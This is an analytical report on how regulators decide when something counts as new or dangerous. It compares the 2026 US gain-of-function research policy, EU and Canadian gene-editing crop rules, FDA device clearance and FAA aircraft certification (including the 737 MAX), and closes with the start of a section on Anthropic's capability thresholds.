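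Before applying for federal money, the researcher who leads a project must decide whether the work is dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and attest to the answer in writing. An official at the institution certifies the application. If the researcher judges the work potentially dangerous, the researcher and an institutional committee of at least five life scientists do an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. If an agency is interested in funding the project, the researcher and committee prepare a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it does not become dangerous gain-of-function research, which is prohibited.

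The plan then goes to a single government-wide review body of officials and experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. It should give its recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 days for emergencies and urgent national-security work. The funding agency makes the final decision.

Once the work begins, researchers must keep checking whether an experiment may have become the prohibited kind. If it may have, they must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. An institution or researcher who fails to recognise and report such a result can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The review body may audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations each year, chosen at random, but the policy sets no minimum.

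The ban mostly excludes purely computational work, even though AI companies already test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. A scientist may use software to design a new pathogen, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved, but a proposal to make that pathogen in a laboratory falls under the policy. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor AI and biology.

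The funding ban doesn't directly cover privately funded research, but institutions that take federal life-science money must evaluate all their life-science projects and report any privately funded ones that qualify. The 2024 policy used similar leverage, as Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times*. Institutions without federal funding don't have to comply, but the government warns that noncompliance may affect their eligibility for funding later.

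The new system was not yet running in late November 2026. Counting from the policy's date, the review body was due by 18 October and agency guidance by 17 November. A week after the guidance deadline, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still advised institutions to watch for guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) had announced that projects flagged in 2025 would stay paused until the agency set its own requirements. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees.

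NIH is also rewriting its general laboratory safety rules, which grew out of worries about recombinant DNA that scientists debated at the 1975 Asilomar meeting. The current rules cover research based on its method, namely combining or synthesising genetic material. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend them to all biological hazards while reducing paperwork for low-risk research.

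### Mousepox

In 2001 Australian scientists reported that they had unintentionally made the mousepox virus deadlier. They wanted to control plagues of mice with a virus that would make the animals infertile. This depended on an immune response, which they tried to strengthen by adding a mouse gene for an immune signal to the virus. The altered virus killed mice from a strain that normally resists mousepox, and it also killed about half of the vaccinated mice. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but the result raised fears that someone could alter smallpox in a similar way.

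A rule based on the old list would not have covered the experiment, since mousepox was not one of the 15 pathogens. The 2026 definition is wide enough to include it, because it covers agents that harm animals and counts dangerous information as a possible consequence. Whether it would have applied before the experiment depends on what result was forecast. The team did not expect a vaccine-resistant virus, but two other scientists in Canberra, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued later in 2001 that the team could have predicted it, because earlier work had shown that the same signal weakens the part of the immune system that clears viruses like mousepox.

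If Müllbacher and Lobigs were right, the information existed but the people planning the experiment did not connect it. A reviewer who specialised in immunity to poxviruses might have. The connection is easier to see after the mice have died, though, and a committee reading hundreds of proposals could probably find published reasons to worry about many harmless ones.

The duty to halt and notify would have applied as soon as the vaccinated mice died. It could have stopped further work and perhaps delayed publication, but the virus already existed.

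### The Boston University coronavirus

A 2022 experiment at Boston University led to a dispute over whether the rules applied to it. Researchers took the Omicron variant's gene for the spike protein, which the COVID-19 virus uses to enter cells, and put it into a strain from the start of the pandemic. They wanted to understand why Omicron caused milder disease, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Debate erupts over necessity of ‘risky’ viral research*. In a type of laboratory mouse that is unusually vulnerable to the virus, the hybrid killed 80 percent of the animals given it, the early strain killed 100 percent, and Omicron killed none.

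Newspapers described a deadly new virus, and NIH rebuked the university for failing to seek permission. Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) points out that the hybrid was less lethal than the original virus. But it was far more lethal to these mice than Omicron, the variant then circulating. Whether the experiment enhanced a virus therefore depends on which virus the hybrid is compared with. The 2026 policy refers to enhancing the harmful consequences of "the biological agent", which leaves the comparison unclear when a scientist combines two agents.

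The university also argued that it did not have to tell NIH about the experiments because NIH had not funded them directly, and that its own biosafety committee and the city's health authorities had approved them. The 2026 policy largely removes the funding argument, since an institution with federal life-science funding must now assess and report such work whoever pays for it. Making the forecast would have been harder, because the researchers were trying to find out how much the spike protein contributed to the severity of disease, and they would not have needed the experiment if they could have predicted the answer confidently. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in the journal *Science*, includes this objection in general form from Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University.

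The government had not publicly objected to other funded experiments, and the Genetic Literacy Project article described oversight as haphazard. Even a well-worded trigger won't work reliably if officials apply it mainly to experiments that get press coverage.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms, mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody can make one yet, and scientists who studied the question in 2024 thought it would take at least another decade.

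Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium. RAND's *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* describes the fear that such bacteria could evade the defences of people, animals and plants and spread faster than society could deploy countermeasures. Scientists raised the problem as early as 1992, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Thirty-eight prominent scientists warned about it in December 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that some scientists who now oppose making mirror bacteria once tried to make them.

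Mirror life is an extreme case of novelty, but the argument for restraint relies mainly on a forecast of harm. Mirror life also fits Hansson's informal criteria well, since a self-replicating organism that ecosystems cannot control might have no limits in space or time. The forecast remains theoretical, because no one has observed an infection with a mirror bacterium. The organism might also struggle to find enough food it could digest.

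Mistakenly banning mirror bacteria would do relatively little harm. The Carnegie Endowment considers them to have little apparent benefit, whereas some people early in the nuclear age expected nuclear explosives to have useful civilian applications. There are no products to withdraw, and few careers depend on finishing the work. Precautions can become much more disruptive once companies have invested in a technology.

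The 2026 policy names mirror organisms in a footnote to the first outcome, so agencies may not fund their creation if the work meets the policy's other conditions. But no government has passed a law against creating them, and some scientists consider a ban premature, according to Huxiu. The footnote also leaves unclear whether the policy covers the intermediate steps. Chemists already make individual mirror-image molecules as possible drugs, which is far from making an organism. Making a mirror-image ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins, would be much closer. If a trigger is defined by the finished organism, someone has to decide which of these steps comes too close to making one.

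### Whether the rules are too strict or too weak

Critics of the 2026 policy argue that it will stop research that protects people from disease. CIDRAP reported that the American Society for Microbiology objected to the policy's broad categories and said it would make responding to outbreaks harder. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), Shahbaz Salehi, who runs infection control at a California hospital, says that ending the funding completely "undermines our primary defense".

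The projects paused in 2025 support part of this complaint. There were 40, according to Huxiu, and about half involved tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and can be treated with antibiotics, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause a sudden dangerous outbreak. Some of the other projects studied antibodies and did not use a pathogen directly. Researchers who develop antibiotics often grow resistant bacteria on purpose to learn how a drug works and how soon it might fail. That work resembles the third outcome on the government's list, although the requirement for serious societal consequences ought to exclude much of it. If most of the 40 projects were as harmless as they appear, the trigger has produced many false alarms, each lasting more than a year.

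The government replies that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products or countermeasures. Reviewers are supposed to weigh a project's contribution to such products against its possible harm, and they can speed up a review during an emergency. But a researcher who wants to know whether a virus could escape a vaccine may have to produce one that does, which is the second outcome on the list. The policy gives little guidance on how much benefit would justify that. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told *Science* that the possible ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026).

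In 2026, NIH revived a research network on emerging diseases but barred it from hunting for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers consider this ban at odds with the network's purpose, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). The seven outcomes don't explain the ban, because collecting a virus from a bat does not give the virus a new function. The danger would come from bringing people into contact with unknown viruses, which is closer to a concern about novelty.

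The case for stronger rules is that the earlier ones relied too much on the judgment of people who wanted the research to go ahead. During the funding pause, David Relman and two Stanford colleagues called for more deliberate oversight because unusually risky experiments were becoming more common, according to Lab Manager. Supporters of the 2024 policy described earlier restrictions as "insufficient to ensure safety and security", according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

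Their main example is the bat coronavirus research that NIH funded in Wuhan. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group, sued NIH for documents about it. The group's article *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes an internal committee that discussed the proposed experiments informally and let them proceed. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers University, argues that the documents show the need for independent oversight. In 2021 NIH disclosed that mice infected with one altered virus had become sicker than those given the virus it was based on. NIH called this result unexpected and faulted EcoHealth Alliance, which held the grant, for not reporting it immediately. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in 2018.

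Defenders of the older system can reply that an unexpected result does not prove the original forecast was careless. The viruses in question were also too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source. Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, argues in the Infection Control Today article that existing safeguards already support safe research, and asks what specific gap another committee would fill. The best answer is probably NIH director Jay Bhattacharya's, that funding agencies should not judge their own projects. The new review body makes such self-review less likely, but it sees only the proposals sent to it and the negative attestations it chooses to audit.

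### Who makes the forecast

Forecasting risk makes it possible to stop a dangerous experiment before it creates anything that could escape. It is also easier to hold back when the work is far from complete, as with mirror life. But the person who knows most about a planned experiment is usually the one who wants to do it. Researchers who attest that their experiment falls outside the rules avoid months of review, and they may sincerely believe what they attest. The institution that checks their answer also benefits if they receive the grant.

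The policy tries to balance these incentives with penalties and audits of up to 25 percent of negative attestations. If researchers submitted 10,000 negative attestations in a year and five were wrong, reviewers auditing at the maximum rate would examine 2,500 proposals and could expect to include only one or two of the five. They would then have to recognise the mistake from the same written plan that misled the researcher and the institution. Random audits may deter lying, but they are a poor way to find rare errors. Reviewers would probably do better to concentrate on experiments that resemble past surprises, while keeping some random checks for dangers they have not thought of.

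Researchers can lose funding for failing to recognise a dangerous result, which gives them a reason to be careful but also a reason to avoid whole subjects. A separate group of forecasters with no stake in the grant could reduce both pressures if its members understood the experiment well enough. In the mousepox case, specialists outside the team may have had the useful knowledge.

AI developers who must predict whether a planned model will become dangerous have a similar conflict of interest. However, they can pause a training run and test the unfinished model, so each forecast needs to cover only the next stretch of training. Biologists may not have a similar chance to test partway, because a single change to a virus can produce the dangerous version.

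## How regulators of crops, medical devices and aircraft decide what counts as new

A novelty trigger applies only when someone decides that a product is new, and regulators decide this in different ways. Some crop regulators look at how breeders changed a plant, while others look at the traits of the resulting plant. American regulators compare most new medical devices with earlier ones. Aviation regulators look for design features that existing rules do not cover. Under each definition, regulators have treated some dangerous products as familiar or delayed some harmless ones.

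### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Many of them were biochemists with less experience of dangerous microbes than microbiologists had, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. *Trust in Science* describes a 1974 letter in which a group of scientists asked their colleagues to stop two kinds of experiment. One kind put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into pieces of DNA that copy themselves. The other joined such DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer.

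The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that individual scientists organised the conference without waiting for governments. The participants partly lifted the pause and adopted two principles: scientists should consider containment when they design an experiment, and the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The participants knew their first estimates would be largely intuitive. According to *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms*, they expected to revise both the estimates and the containment as knowledge grew.

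In 1976 NIH turned these principles into guidelines, the first version of the method-based laboratory rules that it is now rewriting. The guidelines applied even to work with harmless organisms. They banned some experiments and assigned the rest to one of four levels of physical containment. For riskier work, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory.

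Researchers then tested some of the fears. A team at NIH put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. In this form the viral DNA was far less infectious than the ordinary virus. NIH began to relax the guidelines in the late 1970s. By the early 1980s, most experiments were exempt or required little more than standard laboratory practice.

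This is probably the best example of a novelty trigger that wore off as intended. It helped that scientists could do the early experiments on a small scale, in sealed rooms, with organisms chosen for their weakness. The absence of accidents was partly due to those precautions, as it is in drug trials, so it was weaker evidence for relaxing the rules than the polyoma experiment was.

### Regulating the method or the trait

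The European Union applied the same kind of trigger to crops and kept it for much longer. Its 2001 directive defines a genetically modified organism (GMO) as an organism whose genetic material people have altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. Anyone who wants to grow or sell a GMO must first obtain authorisation based on a risk assessment, then label and monitor it.

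The directive exempts mutagenesis, causing mutations without inserting foreign DNA. In 2001 breeders mostly did this by exposing plants to chemicals or radiation and keeping any useful mutants, as EU Law Analysis (2018) explains. Both treatments are artificial and scatter mutations across the genome. The exemption rests on experience, since the directive's preamble refers to techniques with "a long safety record".

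Gene editing, which lets breeders change DNA at a chosen place, raised the question of whether newer forms of mutagenesis were exempt too. A French farming union and eight other groups went to court, and in 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the newer forms were not exempt. *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2018) gives two reasons. Changing a plant's DNA directly can have the same effects as inserting a foreign gene, and the new techniques can produce modified varieties at a rate "out of all proportion" to that of the old ones.

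The court required authorisation for gene-edited plants by default, without evidence that one had caused harm. The French court that referred the case had said that nobody could determine the risks with certainty, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2018). The court's point about speed could justify some extra caution even if each edit is no riskier than a random mutation, because a breeder who can produce many more varieties in a year has more chances to produce a bad one.

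But the French groups were mainly worried about a trait, herbicide resistance, which they feared would spread from crops to weeds and lead farmers to spray more. The French government replied that such problems came from farming practices, not from the plants' properties. Either way, a plant made resistant with radiation would pose the same problem as one made resistant by gene editing, but the ruling left the irradiated plant exempt unless a member state chose to regulate it.

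Canada instead regulates any "plant with novel traits", whether breeders produced it by crossing, mutagenesis or genetic engineering. *Adoption of CRISPR-Cas for crop production* reports that the rules apply when a trait is at least 20 to 30 percent stronger or weaker than in conventional varieties. In the 1990s Canadian regulators assessed an oilseed rape that breeders had made herbicide-tolerant by chemical mutagenesis, the kind of plant that the EU exempts.

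| Plant | EU, under the 2001 directive | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Oilseed rape made herbicide-tolerant with chemicals | Exempt | Assessed |
| Oilseed rape made herbicide-tolerant by gene editing | Authorisation required | Assessed |
| Gene-edited plant with no foreign DNA and no novel trait | Authorisation required | No assessment |

### How well the method predicts the risk

Critics of the European approach argue that a plant's effects depend on its genes and how farmers use it, not on the tool the breeder used. Conventional breeding can also produce a dangerous plant. American breeders developed the Lenape potato by ordinary crossing in the 1960s and withdrew it in 1970 after finding high levels of toxins that potatoes produce naturally. A trigger tied to genetic engineering would have missed it, and one tied to traits would have caught it only if someone had measured the toxins before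 sale.

The exempt methods have also changed, which complicates their safety record. Breeders now cause mutations with ion beams and by sending seeds into space, according to *Advancements in genomic crop techniques and considerations for regulation and food safety*. The resulting mutations are the same kind as before, although their frequency and distribution may differ. If regulators count these refinements as part of an old method but a single precise edit as new, they are partly responding to the methods' names.

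A rule based on the breeding method can also be hard to enforce. A laboratory cannot tell whether a DNA sequence came from gene editing, conventional breeding or a natural mutation when all three can produce the same sequence. An inspector checking whether an imported crop needs authorisation may therefore have to rely on the breeder's paperwork.

Supporters of a method trigger reply that an unfamiliar technique can cause changes that nobody thinks to test for. This happened when an American company edited cattle so that they would not grow horns. The company had reported no unintended changes, but in 2019 FDA scientists found that the animals' genome also contained DNA from the bacteria used in the procedure, including genes for antibiotic resistance. The company had not looked for this DNA. The cattle had the visible trait the company intended, so an assessment of that trait alone would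 have missed the problem.

For plants, the evidence so far favours the critics. The EU's food safety agency, EFSA, has concluded that gene editing causes fewer unintended mutations than random mutagenesis, an older method, and that the mutations are of the same types (Mullins, Bresson and colleagues, 2024, *Scientific opinion on the ANSES analysis of Annex I*). EFSA has also searched the literature twice for hazards specific to the new techniques. Neither search changed its earlier finding that there were none, according to *Gene Flow and Hybridization Potential Between GM/NGT Crops and Conventional Varieties*.

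But the techniques are still changing. The second search, *Literature horizon scan for new scientific data on plants, microorganisms and animals*, discusses a new way to insert, delete or move stretches of DNA millions of letters long. A record of safety with small edits is weak evidence about the safety of changes on that scale, even if breeders and regulators call both gene editing.

### The EU's new test for gene-edited plants

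In June 2026 the EU adopted the *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which replaces the single trigger based on method with a more detailed test. It covers plants whose DNA breeders have edited at chosen places, or to which they have added genes from species that could have been crossed with them. Plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding fall into category 1 and are exempt from the GMO rules. All the others fall into category 2 and still need authorisation, although regulators can adjust how much evidence they require.

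To qualify for category 1, a plant must meet these criteria:

- A targeted edit may replace or insert no more than 20 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, but it may delete any number.
- Each stretch of DNA that codes for a protein may contain no more than three such edits. Edits in the parts of a gene that do not code for protein, or that control when it is active, do not count towards this limit.
- Longer pieces of DNA must be continuous sequences from the plant's own genome or from plants it could be crossed with. They must not interrupt one of the plant's own genes unless the resulting combination already exists among those plants.
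- The total number of changes may not exceed 20 for each basic set of chromosomes, which allows more in plants such as bread wheat that have many sets.
- The breeder must not have intended the changes to make the plant tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide.

Regulators check these criteria before a plant's release but do not assess its risks. They list each category 1 plant in a public database, and sellers must label its seeds. The law excludes animals, fungi and microorganisms because scientists know less about them, so the older novelty trigger still applies to those organisms.

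The European Commission says that the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Gene-edited plants remain under the old GMO rules until then. The Commission still has to specify what evidence breeders must submit.

The limit of 20 changes comes from a comparison with nature. Mullins and colleagues, writing about the 2023 draft, estimate that an ordinary maize plant has 20 to 30 mutations that its parents lacked, and that random mutagenesis produces at least a thousand times as many. They call the limit conservative. But they put the natural mutation rate anywhere from one in 100 million DNA letters per generation to one in 10 billion. One copy of the maize genome has about 2.3 billion letters, so the higher rate gives 23 mutations and the lower one gives fewer than one. The comparison with random mutagenesis is therefore more reliable than the one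 with spontaneous mutation.

Advocates of looser rules and advocates of stricter ones both object to these numbers. Seed World's *EU NGT Regulation*, an opinion article from the seed trade, objects that a tiny edit can have a large effect while a longer one may be biologically familiar. *The Potential of NGTs to Overcome Constraints in Plant Breeding* finds no scientific justification for a limit of 20 and argues that the location of a change matters at least as much as its size. Changing a single DNA letter in the right gene can be enough to produce herbicide tolerance, which supports both objections.

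EFSA largely concedes the point. Mullins and colleagues agree that the size of a change does not indicate what it will do, and say the criteria measure equivalence to conventional plants, not risk. That defence works only if conventional plants are an acceptable comparator. They mostly are, because people have eaten them for a long time, but the Lenape potato, a conventionally bred variety withdrawn for its high levels of toxic glycoalkaloids, would also have counted as equivalent.

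Lawmakers then added a trigger based on traits. Herbicide-tolerant plants are excluded from category 1 even if their mutations could occur in nature. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Statement of the Council's Reasons* (2026) describes the excluded traits as potentially harmful to sustainability. The final law is therefore mixed. The method determines whether the law applies, the size and number of changes determine how new the plant is, and either of two traits excludes a plant from category 1 regardless of how new it is.

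The exemption could cover most of the plants now in development. *Where does the EU-path on new genomic techniques lead us?* examined 148 planned products and found enough information to place 85 in one of the two categories under the 2023 draft. Of these, 80 (94 percent) would have gone into category 1 and so avoided a risk assessment. The share under the final law may be lower because of the excluded traits. If EFSA is right about the risks, the old rules would have produced about 80 false alarms.

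*Combining AI and new genomic techniques to ‘fine-tune’ plants* calls any threshold based on the number of mutations pointless and instead supports a decision tree from the French food safety agency, ANSES. Every edited plant would get a short initial review, and those that raised no concerns could move quickly to approval. This would catch some unintended changes that a mutation count misses, but breeders would have to supply data on many harmless plants.

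Regulators will also find it hard to learn from experience without a record of which plants breeders have edited. *Market introduction of plant varieties and products with gene-edited traits* notes that many countries, including China, exempt edited plants that contain no foreign DNA and do not require breeders to register them. If such a plant caused an allergy years later, investigators might not know which other plants had the same edit.

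### Medical devices and substantial equivalence

When Congress tightened federal control of medical devices in 1976, many kinds were already on sale. It let manufacturers avoid the full approval process for most new devices by showing "substantial equivalence" to an existing one. This route is called 510(k) clearance, after a section of the law, and the earlier device used as the comparator is called the predicate.

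A new device is substantially equivalent to its predicate if it has the same intended use and the same technology. Different technology is acceptable if it raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the manufacturer shows that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. Once the FDA has cleared a device, other manufacturers can use it as a predicate.

The advantage of clearing a device based on its equivalence to an older one is that a company doesn't have to run a large clinical trial each time it changes the handle on a surgical tool. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a clearance, compared with 1,200 hours on a full approval. The Court added that the review was mainly about equivalence, not safety. A device can therefore be cleared because it is equivalent to an older one that nobody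 properly tested.

In 2005 DePuy, owned by Johnson & Johnson, obtained clearance for an artificial hip called the ASR XL without a clinical trial. Most artificial hips had a plastic lining in the socket, but in this one a metal ball moved against a metal cup. The cup was also shallower than usual, which made the ball more likely to wear against its rim. Wear released particles of cobalt and chromium that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled the hip in August 2010, along with a related product sold outside the United States. By then surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of these devices worldwide, and British records showed that around 13 percent of the ASR XL hips needed replacing within five years.

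In 2013 Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the hip's predicates in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found 95 devices, going back more than five decades. Some of the oldest were metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had largely abandoned because too many failed. These hips could still serve as predicates because the law excludes a device only if the FDA or a court has removed it from the market.

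Doctors in Australia noticed the problem before the worldwide recall because a national registry tracked the outcome of every hip replacement. DePuy withdrew the product there in 2009. A good registry can limit the damage when a novelty trigger misses a dangerous device, but only after some patients have received it.

Recall studies suggest that the ASR XL was not an isolated case. In 2011 Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen examined 113 devices that the FDA had recalled between 2005 and 2009 because they could cause serious injury or death. Eighty of them (71 percent) had reached the market through 510(k) clearance, and 21 had gone through full approval. Many serious failures therefore came from products that regulators had classed as familiar. This doesn't mean that a cleared device is more likely to be recalled, because the FDA clears far more devices than it approves.

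A 2023 study in *JAMA* by Kadakia and colleagues examined devices that the FDA had placed under its most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021, and identified predicates for 127 of them. Of these, 56 (44 percent) had at least one predicate that had also had such a recall. Recalled devices were about six times as likely to have such a predicate as similar devices without a recall. A manufacturer that copies a design can also copy its flaws, though some of the association may arise because certain types of product are hard to make safely.

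In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, recommended replacing the 510(k) process because it was never designed to establish safety. The FDA kept the process, but in 2016 it required full approval for metal-on-metal hip implants, which ended that chain of clearances.

### How small steps add up

A chain of equivalent products can end far from where it began. Suppose each new device is 95 percent similar to the one before, and these similarities multiply. After 20 steps, the latest device is only about 36 percent similar to the first (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36), although no reviewer saw a change of more than 5 percent.

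Multiplying the percentages assumes that each step changes a random 5 percent of the features, including some that earlier steps already changed. After 20 steps, nothing of the original would be left if every step changed a different 5 percent of it, but the device would still be 95 percent similar if every step changed the same 5 percent. Real devices don't have a single similarity score, and one small feature can matter more than all the rest, as the shallow cup did.

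A regulator can limit this drift by comparing each new product with a fixed original as well as with its predecessor. If a device had to stay at least 90 percent similar to the last version that went through a full trial, the manufacturer would have to run a new trial at the third step, when the similarity falls to about 86 percent. The regulator would then compare later versions with the newly tested one.

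In 2018 the FDA proposed encouraging manufacturers to choose predicates less than ten years old. This would discourage comparisons with obsolete devices but do little about drift. A manufacturer could still choose last year's model, which might be many steps removed from any device tested in a trial.

The EU's new crop rules leave a similar but smaller gap. If a breeder makes further edits to a category 1 plant, regulators must check the result again. But if a breeder crosses two category 1 plants, the offspring keep that status without another check, even if they inherit more edits than the law would allow in a newly edited plant. This may be harmless, since conventional breeding mixes genes in the same way. The EU's exemption for AI models that resemble earlier ones involves a similar choice about what to compare a new model with.

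### Special conditions for aircraft

In aviation, the FAA issues a type certificate once a manufacturer shows that a design meets a detailed list of safety standards. If the design has a "novel or unusual" feature that the standards do not adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions for that aircraft, which must provide the same level of safety as the existing rules. The FAA therefore judges novelty against its existing rules, and a feature counts as new if those rules were written without it in mind.

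The Boeing 787 shows that this trigger can work as intended without preventing the failure. Because airliners had not used large lithium-ion batteries in this way before, the FAA issued special conditions in 2007 that required protection against overheating and fire. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries overheated within ten days in January 2013, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. Regulators grounded the 787 until Boeing redesigned the battery's casing and other protections.

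The FAA had identified the right component, but Boeing's tests and analysis had not adequately allowed for a short circuit in one cell spreading to the others. Engineers can use a novelty trigger to decide which parts to examine, but they still have to anticipate how those parts could fail.

A separate rule covers changes to aircraft that already have a type certificate. The manufacturer needs a new certificate if a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole design again. For a smaller change, the manufacturer can amend the existing certificate. The changed aircraft must generally meet the standards in force when the manufacturer applies. Older standards can still apply if the change is not significant, if the part of the aircraft in question is not affected by it, or if meeting the newer standard would be impractical or add little to safety.

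These exceptions have a reasonable purpose. A manufacturer that had to bring the entire aircraft up to date with every improvement might delay safety improvements to an existing model. But the exceptions also give manufacturers an incentive to present their changes as small.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and Boeing sold several later generations under amendments to the same certificate. The 737 MAX, certified in 2017, had larger engines mounted further forward and higher than on earlier 737s. In some manoeuvres the engines tended to push the nose up, which changed how the controls felt to the pilot. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

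Airlines wanted an aircraft that their existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. A congressional investigation later found notes from a 2013 Boeing meeting that warned of a "greater certification and training impact" if the company emphasised that MCAS was a new function. The notes recommended describing MCAS outside the company as an addition to the 737's existing speed trim system, which also moved the stabiliser automatically.

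Calling MCAS familiar had some basis, since Boeing had already put software of the same name on a military tanker. But the tanker's version used two sensors to measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, and its pilots could override it by pulling back on the control column. The 737 version relied on one such sensor at a time, and pulling back did not stop it.

MCAS also changed during development. The first version acted only when the aircraft had both a high angle of attack and strong acceleration, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. After test flights, Boeing extended the software to lower speeds, where acceleration would be too weak to serve as a second check, so it removed the acceleration condition. It also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software could act again after the pilot had corrected it. A safety analysis that Boeing gave the FAA still listed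 the original limit of 0.6 degrees.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS malfunction and respond within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and described the outcome as catastrophic. At Boeing's request, the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements group about how the software worked. A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.

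On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air flight repeatedly until it crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA warned pilots about the fault and how to respond to it. That December it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days.

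By December 2018, the issue had shifted from whether MCAS was new to how the FAA should respond to its estimate of serious danger. No rule required the FAA to ground the aircraft based on that estimate.

An international panel of aviation regulators reviewed the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. It found that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete and integrated function, and that separate groups had received information about it in fragments. Each group could judge its own piece a modest change. The panel also criticised the rule on changed designs for letting engineers examine altered parts without adequately considering their effects on the whole aircraft and its crew.

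When the FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time they detected a high angle of attack. It also required pilots to train in a simulator. These precautions were fairly ordinary compared with the 20-month grounding.

### What the 2020 reform changed

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers of large airliners to tell the FAA about any system that can change the aircraft's flight path or operate a critical control without a command from the pilot. They must also report later changes to such systems, and they face civil penalties for omissions. Because this duty depends on what a system does, a manufacturer can no longer keep a system out of the review by calling it an extension of an old one.

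The law also requires that, before the FAA lets a manufacturer's own employees check critical features on its behalf, the agency review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Congress also told the FAA to revise its process for changed designs so that reviewers evaluate how the changes affect the whole aircraft.

These measures would probably have brought MCAS to the attention of more senior reviewers, particularly after Boeing made it more powerful. But they still depend on the manufacturer to describe its system accurately, because the FAA cannot inspect every line of code. The categories are also based on the last accident, so if a dangerous feature affected neither the flight path nor critical controls, someone at Boeing or the FAA would still have to recognise it as "novel or unusual".

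Congress was also reluctant to remove all the advantages of an old certificate. The 2020 law barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting the crew to faults, a requirement from which Boeing had obtained an exception for the 737 MAX. Two further versions of the 737 MAX were not ready in time, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements. Supporters of the exemption argued that pilots who moved between versions of the 737 would be safer with the same alerts in all of them. That argument has some merit, but the exemption also means that a design from the 1960s can still justify not meeting a newer standard.

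## Anthropic's capability thresholds, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy starts from what an AI model can do, whereas crop, device and aircraft regulators first ask how a new product differs from an old one. Anthropic published the voluntary policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026, explaining the changes, so it is probably the best-documented capability trigger in AI. The policy also includes a kind of novelty trigger, because Anthropic has to decide when a model has changed enough since its last tests to need new ones.

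### From threat to safeguard

Anthropic begins with a threat model, a specific account of how an AI model might contribute to a catastrophe. For example, someone with an undergraduate science degree might make and release a biological weapon with a model's help. The company uses this threat model to define a capability threshold, which a model reaches if it could significantly help such a person. Anthropic then runs evaluations to estimate whether a model has reached the threshold. If it has, the matching safeguards take effect.

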